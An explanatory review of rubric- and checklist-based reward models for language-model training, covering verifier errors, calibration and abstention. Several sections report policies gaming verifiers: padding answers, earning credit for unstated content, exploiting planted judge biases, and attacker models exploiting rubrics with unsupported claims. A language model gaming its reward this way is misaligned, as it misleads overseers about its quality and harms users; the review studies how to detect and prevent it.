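| Principles, without reasoning | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
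| Principles, with reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The reasoning model did best on the first two benchmarks, which mostly test correctness, but did worse than the Bradley-Terry model on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity.

The principle-based models also had help that the Bradley-Terry model did not. For each category of each benchmark, the researchers chose the principle to apply, such as "correctness of answer" for maths. Some choices are odd, including "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems. If the researchers chose principles by comparing benchmark scores, the results are too optimistic. Much of the benefit depends on choosing the right principle. When the researchers had the faster model judge everything by "accuracy of information",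 its lead over the Bradley-Terry model fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and from 7.4 to 2.0 points on JudgeBench.

The researchers also used the reasoning reward model to train a policy. Each training prompt came with one principle. The reward model used it to score the responses, but the policy never saw it. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model could not reason before scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the principles.

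### Principles or rationales

RLBFF is the competitor from the previous section that scored within a point of the Qwen team's rationale-trained model. The results table in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* lists it as "Principles-Qwen32B", cites the RLBFF paper and repeats that paper's scores of 86.2% and 81.4% (average 83.8%). The Qwen team's model scored 87.1% and 82.0% (average 84.6%).

This small difference does not settle whether principles or rationales make the better training target. RLBFF used Qwen3-32B, while the Qwen team's best result came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its 14-billion-parameter model averaged 82.9%. Both teams used HelpSteer3, but RLBFF reduced the reviews to yes-or-no principles that several reviewers shared, and the Qwen team kept detailed lists of faults. In the tests, RLBFF's model scored one response at a time by a principle the researchers supplied, while the Qwen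 model compared two responses and had to produce its own criteria. The 0.6-point gap on JudgeBench amounts to only two or three of its few hundred comparisons.

A fair test would train two copies of the same model on the same reviews, one on each target, and give both the same information at test time. Researchers could also combine the two methods, using the rationale model to select the questions that matter and the principle model to answer them.

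### A checklist or a single yes or no

Dash and colleagues tested more directly whether splitting up a judgement helps. They used prompts with requirements that programs can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items. A second language model answered yes or no to each item, and the reward was the share of yes answers. For comparison, the second model gave a single yes-or-no judgement of the whole response.

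Before this training, the policy, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of similar requirements. The table shows its scores afterwards.

| Verifier | Trained with checklists | Trained with a single judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Checklists clearly helped with the weaker verifier and made almost no difference with the stronger one. Training with the checking programs themselves reached 88.9%.

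The researchers explain this as a trade-off between noise and bias. If a verifier makes independent errors on K items, the variance of the average answer is at most 1/(4K), while the variance of a single yes-or-no answer can be as high as ¼. But the average is biased because it gives partial credit to a response that should fail. The researchers measured how often each verifier recognised a satisfied requirement and how often it caught a violated one, both for single items and for whole responses. Those error rates can be used to calculate how a six-item checklist would perform if the errors were independent.

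| | Average reward, fully correct response | Average reward, one of six items missed | Difference | Typical noise | Difference ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B, checklist | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 20B, single judgement | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 120B, checklist | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 120B, single judgement | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The checklist gives a near miss almost as much reward as a correct response, but its noise is low enough for the difference to show. With the 20B verifier, the ratio of this difference to the noise is more than twice that of a single judgement. With the 120B verifier, the checklist's advantage almost disappears, as it did in the training results. Longer checklists would not help with near misses, because going from six items to 24 would divide the difference by four but only halve the noise.

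Some of the apparent errors in the single judgements may be reasonable. The programs check only formal requirements, while a language model judging the whole response may also consider its content. Dash and colleagues imagine a request for two science-fiction books and a response that lists *1984*. A program that counts list items would pass the response, but a judge might object that the book is political fiction.

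The quality of the questions mattered as much as the choice of verifier. In shorter runs with the 20B verifier, checklists written by the untrained policy led to a score of 75.1%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1's checklists and 85.9% for the true list of requirements. Switching from the policy's checklists to DeepSeek-R1's therefore added 7.3 points, while keeping the policy's checklists and switching to the 120B verifier added 5.9. The score did not improve when the untrained policy was the verifier, even with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

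These experiments all used the same policy and the same type of task, in which the prompt states the requirements and the response usually shows whether the policy met them. A code reviewer's requirements are often unwritten, so a checklist generated from the task description would miss many of them. Past reviews are a better source of questions, as long as someone removes the questions that depend on what only the reviewer knew.

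## How checklist rewards are gamed, and what they leave out

A list of checkable questions can fail as a reward in two ways. The verifier may answer a question wrongly, for instance by counting a comment about missing data as a null check. Or the list may omit something that matters, such as whether the code is readable, even if the verifier answers every question correctly. A more accurate verifier reduces only the first kind of failure.

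Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak training verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The runs otherwise differed only in subject.

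### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

To find wrong answers, the researchers had three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses against the same rubrics. This panel played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as

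weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria worth 5, 3, 1 and 1 points, and the whole panel rejects the 3-point criterion and one of the 1-point criteria. The rejected criteria account for 4 of the 10 points, so the exploitation rate is 40%.

| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel's majority | Exploitation rate during training |
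|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel member could find in the response. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

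The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse, because as real improvements run out, false credits make up a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same. Scores on HealthBench, which another model graded, are more direct evidence of whether the policy is getting worse. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain (the paper's text gives 25%, but its table of scores doesn't support that figure). With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end.

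Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate a lower bound because it ignores cases where the panel is split. That assumes the panel is right when it is unanimous. When they compared all the graders with medical and scientific experts, the unanimous panel matched the experts' verdicts with a macro-F1 of about 80 in both subjects. GPT-OSS-120B also scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The evidence against the weak verifier is therefore fairly solid, but some of the 15 to 28% exploitation rate for the strong verifier may come from the panel's mistakes.

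### Crediting what the response never stated

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit and the panel unanimously refused it. GPT-5.4 described the logical error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types.

| Error | Share of cases | What the verifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepted one part of a requirement with several parts |
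| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Credited something the response did not state |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related idea, or the right general topic |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same. They also hardly changed between subjects or during training.

Developers can probably prevent many errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria, as the claim checklist in the previous section requires. The verifiers made these errors even though the grading prompt included an instruction to answer "false" if a response failed any part of a criterion.

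Credit for unstated content is harder to prevent. In about half of these cases, the required claim was missing, and the verifier inferred it from the context or from what was generally plausible. In the rest, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. For example, one criterion in the study's rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. If a response says only that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, a verifier with the relevant medical knowledge can easily fill in the explanation and give credit, even though the patient reading the response may not be able to fill it in.

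The same thing could happen in code review. The question "Does any supplied test call the changed function with empty input?" meets every criterion for a good question, and it can be answered from the test files. But if a test is named "handles edge cases", a verifier might answer yes based on the name alone. A policy rewarded for this would learn to give tests reassuring names. Removing questions about hidden context is therefore not enough, because a verifier can also invent evidence for a question it could have answered correctly. Requiring it to quote the line that contains the empty input would make the error easier to catch, since a program can check that the quoted line exists.

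### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Three frontier judges are expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy made those responses with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

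gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.2 would mean that a typical token is about 18% less likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like the ones it writes when it can read the rubric.

Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training verifier's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, however, stopping at the right time made little difference. Across the three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward had a panel score at most 1.8% below the best, and the checkpoint chosen by the gap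 was at most 0.13% below.

The measurement also showed that much of the policy's difficulty was in knowing what the rubric rewarded. Before training, the policy scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the criteria. Without them, it never scored above 0.38 in the weak-verifier run, even after training.

The gap cannot be used to find what the rubric omits, because it is measured against a response written to satisfy that rubric. If the rubric omits clarity, a policy can close the gap while its responses become harder to understand.

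### When a cheap verifier is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about weak verifiers. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 verifiers. Three frontier models then graded the policies, and the researchers averaged the results.

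The table shows some results on a mix of easier and harder HealthBench tasks. Agreement is the F1 score between the verifier's judgements and those of the frontier models.

| Training verifier | Agreement | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
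| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | Not available |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Grok 4.20 agreed with the frontier models less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but produced a much better policy. Gemma 4 26B came close to the best verifier and cost 45 cents per thousand tasks graded, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored one point out of 100 below the best available and achieved 95% of the possible improvement.

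Agreement predicts so little partly because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. If a lenient verifier wrongly credits a criterion in all eight responses, it raises every score by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the error. Errors affect training only when they favour some responses over others, but agreement counts all errors equally.

The paper's title overstates its results. The policy trained with Qwen3 8B as its verifier ended up performing far worse than when it started, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the smallest policy's responses shrank to about one token. On the mixed tasks, seven of the eleven verifiers with results for that policy left it worse than before training. The researchers acknowledge that very weak verifiers can do harm and that verifiers are not interchangeable.

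The two studies conflict less than they appear to. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier in Scale AI's experiments, is one of the inexpensive verifiers in Plesner and colleagues' study, which does not include GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the new credit was false, while Plesner and colleagues measured how good the final policy was. A policy can improve even when much of its new credit is false. In the Scale AI medical runs, the policy trained with the weak verifier gained 0.063 on HealthBench and the one trained with the strong verifier gained 0.102, so the weak verifier produced 62% of the strong verifier's improvement despite an exploitation rate of 65%.

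The studies differ more in what they imply about error types. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which random errors at rates of up to 20% barely affected training on coding tasks. GPT-4o-mini's errors, however, were systematic. On science questions, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%, and its false credit followed patterns that a policy could learn. Plesner and colleagues did not analyse which errors their verifiers made or test specifically for reward hacking, but they noticed that responses to the legal and financial questions grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. Because their graders used the same kind of rubric as the training verifiers, the scores cannot show whether the extra text was useful or padding.

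The two studies suggest that a moderately accurate, inexpensive verifier often trains a policy well, as long as the developer tests it in a short training run first. Measuring how well verifiers agree with a better judge on a fixed set of responses helps exclude the worst verifiers, but is much less useful for ranking the rest.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, researchers cannot easily tell which of a verifier's habits a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias of their own. In their system, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against the rubric and another looks for a single irrelevant feature:

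reward = rubric score + α × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a set format, and praise for the response itself. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus while doing worse on the task.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. On the health questions, it began around step 68 for the blessings bias and around step 91 for the bias involving particular words, but not until step 460 for the self-praise bias.

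The researchers explain these differences by how often each feature accompanied good work early in training. They divided the odds that a successful response contained the feature by the odds for an unsuccessful one. This ratio was about 1 for the features the policy exploited early. For self-praise it was between 0.5 and 0.6, meaning self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, so training on the rubric initially discouraged it. The explanation is plausible, though six runs are few. Awkwardly, it implies that the biases a policy finds first may be the ones that look most like quality.

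Without the added bias, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. With the bonuses for words and blessings, it still rose, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would have missed the hacking in these two cases.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training records for the start of hacking without seeing the two parts of the reward. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases. The planted biases are large and consistent, but a real verifier's biases are probably weaker, mixed together and harder to find.

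### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

The experiments so far concern undeserved credit. Rubrics also leave things out, so answers can get worse even when the policy deserves the credit it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare responses from the policy trained in their strong-verifier medical run with the original model's responses on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

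The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

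When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its response also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false did not change. The extra errors seem to come from longer responses rather than lower accuracy. That distinction matters little to a patient who acts on a single false claim.

The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Some patients might prefer the longer answers, but the study did not ask any. The study also does not prove that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline, because the researchers did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. The same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding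 faults. But the policy was never trained on those rubrics, so the smaller fall is not evidence of how training on them would have affected it.

A better verifier reduced the fall in overall quality. When GPT-5.4 made the comparisons, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the original.

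### Why unrewarded qualities decline

A policy that ignores conciseness might be expected to leave it alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why it usually gets worse. Their model describes the world by a number of attributes, all of which a person values. The mathematical assumptions are roughly these:

- the person is always better off with more of any attribute;
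- a shared limit means that more of one attribute leaves less room for the others;
- the reward depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of them;
- the agent continues until the reward is as high as it can be.

If the process converges, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the agent can give up some of that attribute to gain more of a rewarded one.

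In an invented example, a policy has 16 units of effort to divide between making a code change thorough and making it clear. The score for each quality is the base-2 logarithm of the effort put into it, so doubling the effort adds one point. The reviewer values the two qualities equally, but the reward measures only thoroughness.

| Effort on thoroughness and clarity | Thoroughness (the reward) | Clarity | Value to the reviewer |
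|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 14 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 8 and 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 14 and 2 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 15 and 1 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| 15.99 and 0.01 | 4.0 | −6.6 | −2.6 |

At first, the reward and the value rise together. After the equal split, each further gain in thoroughness is smaller and comes with a larger loss of clarity. Thoroughness can never exceed 4 points, but clarity can fall without limit.

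Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such losses are unavoidable exactly when, for every level of value, the achievable states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. In the example, thoroughness can contribute at most 4, so the value is negative once the policy pushes clarity below −4. When the condition holds, any incomplete reward of this kind can make the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

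The condition does not always hold. If the policy could always trade one point of clarity for one point of thoroughness, with a total of 6, the reward would keep rising while the value stayed at 6. Real losses are also limited, since a response can only be so long, and developers stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum. So the theorem is a poor guide to how much damage a particular run will do. But it does explain the direction of the medical results, because completeness and conciseness compete for the same space and only one of them earned much reward.

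### Paying for the work that can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers would drop whatever the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

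The economists' model supports the critics under certain conditions. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's attention to detail. If a job done without any attention to detail is worthless, and the builder can spend each hour on either task, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw all the builder's effort to punctuality. This result assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

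When the neglected task is less essential, a bonus may still be worthwhile. For a worker who does not mind risk and who puts some effort into both tasks, their formula for the best rate of pay reduces to

pay for measured work = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value of another unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of another unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. Suppose another test is worth 3 and a unit of clarity is worth 4. If each test displaces half a unit of clarity, the best rate is 3 − 2 = 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the rate is 3 − 4 = −1, and the employer should discourage tests even though they are useful. But if writing a test helps the programmer simplify the code and adds half a unit of clarity, the rate rises to 3 + 2 = 5. Before weighting a criterion, developers should therefore ask what the policy will do less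 well in order to meet it.

A language model is not an employee, but like the builder, it does a reasonable job before anyone offers a reward, so training it on a rubric could make its work worse. The equivalent of a fixed salary is to train less on the rubric, by stopping early or by penalising changes from the original model. Scaling down all the points in the rubric would not work with the algorithm described at the start, because it divides each reward by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the reduction.

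Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict what workers do instead of changing what they earn. Similarly, a limit on response length can enforce conciseness instead of rewarding it. The limit is easy to check, but a policy may write right up to it, as the responses to legal and financial questions nearly did.

### Repairing the checklist

The most direct fix is to penalize known faults. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this but did not test whether it works. The size and form of the penalty both matter. If an extra sentence has a 30% chance of meeting a 2-point criterion and a 20% chance of containing a false claim, it gains 0.6 points on average before any penalty. The penalty for each false claim then has to exceed 3 points for the sentence to lower the expected score. If the verifier catches only half of the false claims, the penalty has to exceed 6 points.

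Rubrics often contain a weaker version, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements". A response loses these points at its first error, so further errors carry no extra penalty. In the medical run, the policy met criteria of this kind only 36% of the time before training, so extra errors in many responses probably went unpenalized. Penalizing each error would preserve the deterrent, but the verifier would then have to determine whether each claim is true, which is much harder than detecting whether a topic appears. If it can't, the rubric may reward a confident answer that the evidence does not support.

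Penalties also cover only the faults someone anticipated. Developers can revise the rubric during training, and several of the Scale AI researchers had earlier worked on a method that derives new criteria from pairwise comparisons of responses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for such revisions. They show that a person who keeps changing the rewarded attributes to suit the current state can benefit where a fixed reward would eventually do harm. In the example with two attributes, a developer could stop rewarding thoroughness after the equal split and start rewarding clarity. If the new reward stayed in place, it would push the policy too far toward clarity, so the developer would have to switch again.

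This requires somebody to notice when the value starts to fall, which the rubric score will not show. They need a person, or a model without the rubric, to judge the whole response. If that person is the reviewer in the running example, the judgement can again depend on hidden context. For example, the reviewer may reject the new changes because of a freeze, but the developer may think the reviewer wants clearer code and add the wrong criterion. Each new question therefore needs the same check as the original ones.

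The remaining option is to put the overall judgement into the reward. The medical results give a rough idea of how much weight it would need. The share of the rubric that the policy satisfied rose by 13.5 percentage points, while its overall rating fell by 1.02 points on a scale with a range of 6, or 17 percentage points. If the overall rating has a weight of λ and the rubric has the rest, the original model scores higher than the trained policy when

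17λ > 13.5(1 − λ)

which means that λ must be above about 44%. A smaller weight might be enough if it applied from the start of training, because the policy could then find responses that do well on both. Still, a token 10% would not have reversed this particular result.

A large holistic score brings back a judgement that nobody can check against evidence. A model that learns the score from reviewers' verdicts again averages over freezes that are missing from its input. A general language model also lacks information about the freeze, and using its score makes its preferences for certain words or tones part of the reward. CHERRL shows how quickly a policy can find such preferences. Developers could instead keep the overall judgement out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop training or revise the rubric. The policy would then have less opportunity to exploit the judge, although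 choosing among many checkpoints this way still selects for the judge's biases.

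## When the evidence does not settle the question

Developers can remove a question before training if the verifier's material never contains the answer. Many questions are harder to sort because this varies from case to case. The verifier can answer the billing question, for example, only if a supplied test runs the job. If none does, a verifier limited to yes or no has to guess, and the policy learns from the guess.

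Verifiers can guess when they lack evidence. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested models that judge a robot's progress from video. In one test format, most of the models reported progress even when no camera view showed the task. The study recommends that a verifier report missing evidence separately from a low score. Two standard fact-checking datasets, FEVER and AVeriTeC, already include a "not enough evidence" verdict, as *MiniVer-V* (2026) points out.

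Offering a third answer does not ensure that a model will use it well. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that large models tend to answer wrongly when the supplied context is insufficient, while small ones abstain or make mistakes even when it is sufficient. Training with a yes-or-no reward can make this worse, because it reinforces guessing when a guess happens to be right. *Reflect-R1* (2026) describes a model that had to name an ingredient inside a closed, opaque box. The model wrote that the image did not show the ingredient, then guessed anyway because it had no other option.

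### The price of a wrong answer

The simplest remedy gives the verifier 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If the verifier's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

This is positive only when q exceeds L/(1 + L). Suppose a verifier assigns a 70% probability to a module not being frozen, which is the best estimate it can make in the running example.

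| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Expected reward for "not frozen" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 | Abstain |

Without a penalty for mistakes, guessing always raises a model's expected score. *TIAR* (2026) notes that TruthRL, an earlier training method, used a penalty of 1 and so fixed the threshold at 50%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions to make the penalty for a mistake clear. The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives a penalty of 3 for that threshold, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.

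A model can fail to learn the threshold even when the formula is right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces one such failure to the training algorithm's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group of 16 sampled answers contains 4 wrong answers and 12 abstentions. After the division, each wrong answer counts as −1.73 whether the penalty is 3 or 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

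He and colleagues removed the division and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold had little effect on earlier methods. But 81% is well short of 90%, so a developer could not treat the threshold as a guarantee of accuracy.

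A verifier can also be confident without evidence. If freezes affected only 5% of look-alike changes, the verifier could be 95% sure that a module was not frozen without knowing anything about that module. It would exceed the 75% threshold, always answer "not frozen", and miss every freeze. Only a penalty above 19 would make it abstain. A developer who wants the verifier to abstain whenever the material doesn't settle the question should therefore reward abstention directly in those cases, using labels from someone who sees only what the verifier sees. *MiniVer-V* instead has the system gather evidence and return "insufficient" if the evidence never reaches a set standard.

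A judge should receive less reward for abstaining when it could have found the answer. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge that can investigate a computer's state before deciding, and gives unresolved verdicts the lowest reward.

### Asking for a probability

Developers can ask the verifier for a probability instead of choosing a threshold in advance. They can then grade that probability with the Brier score, the squared gap used earlier to find the verifier's best prediction, where lower is better. For a claim that is true 70% of the time, a verifier that states 70% gets 0.21 on average, one that states 50% gets 0.25, and one that states 100% gets 0.30. The verifier therefore scores best by reporting the probability it believes, and anyone can later apply a different threshold to that probability.

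The Brier score has a loophole if the model also chooses its answer. A model could give an absurd answer, state that it had no chance of being right, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding a point for correctness. Their method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

correct − (q − correct)²

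where q is now the stated probability and "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while the absurd answer would earn 0.

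He and colleagues show how this method relates to thresholds. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers at every threshold up to 70% and abstains at every higher one. If the score at threshold t is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, then adding up the scores over all thresholds and doubling the total gives exactly the RLCR reward.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each required two supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the evidence was often insufficient. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other datasets, calibration error was 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR, which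 is still too large for a confidence threshold to be much use.

### Choosing which answers to trust

A perfectly calibrated verifier can still be no help in deciding which answers to trust. If it is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its confidence is accurate but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained directly for this separation in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. In selective prediction, a model answers only the questions it is most likely to get right and leaves the rest to someone else.

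Their method ranks a large batch of answers by stated confidence. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one an equal penalty, and both increase with the answer's rank. An answer more confident than 90% of the batch gains or loses about 3.3 times as much as one in the middle. On the two-paragraph questions, each model's most confident 10% of answers were 66.0% accurate with this method, 53.5% with RLCR and 45.5% with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error was higher than with RLCR, at 0.24 against 0.05.

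The researchers also tested the models on medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. The new method answered only 38 of the 1,273 questions (3.0%) and got 30 of those right (78.9%). RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), so one more right answer would have put it above the target. With so few answers, the comparison is weak evidence about which method is safer in medicine. But neither method could reach 75% accuracy without declining almost every question.

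A reward model that abstained so often would give the policy little to learn from. Developers could lower the threshold for minor criteria, or have people judge the uncertain cases.

### Rubrics that demand an answer

A cautious verifier does not help if the rubric rewards unjustified certainty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models write such rubrics. Its benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that asks for a kind of answer the documents cannot support. Each task also has a certificate that lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and must not claim.

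One task asks for a single probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that treated the lack of trials as evidence of no effect and gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

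The test has four steps. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. An attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as highly as possible. A judge then scores this answer and a prepared honest one, and an oracle, which is another language model, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited when

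attacker's score ≥ honest answer's score, and the attacker's answer violates the certificate

Across eleven rubric writers, the exploitation rate on 150 tasks ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The type of task mattered more than the writer. For three Claude models with results by task type, the rate was 52 to 60% when the documents contained too little evidence, 16 to 24% when credible sources conflicted, and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

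Qin and colleagues studied 45 tasks that had defeated at least two of three earlier rubric writers. Exploitation rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that simply rewarded decisive answers was exploited in 64% of the tasks, and seven of the eleven writers did no better. The attacker may have learned from their detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claims to make. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate for all three models tested, but only to between 22% and 49%.

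Rubrics written directly from the certificates were exploited in none of the 45 tasks. This suggests that a suitable rubric can reward honest answers to questions the evidence does not settle, but the test is partly circular because the oracle uses the same certificate to identify violations. The certificates can also be wrong. An early one, for the question of whether vitamin D reduces mortality, prohibited an unsupported yes but let a confident no pass as honest. The researchers corrected it to prohibit both.

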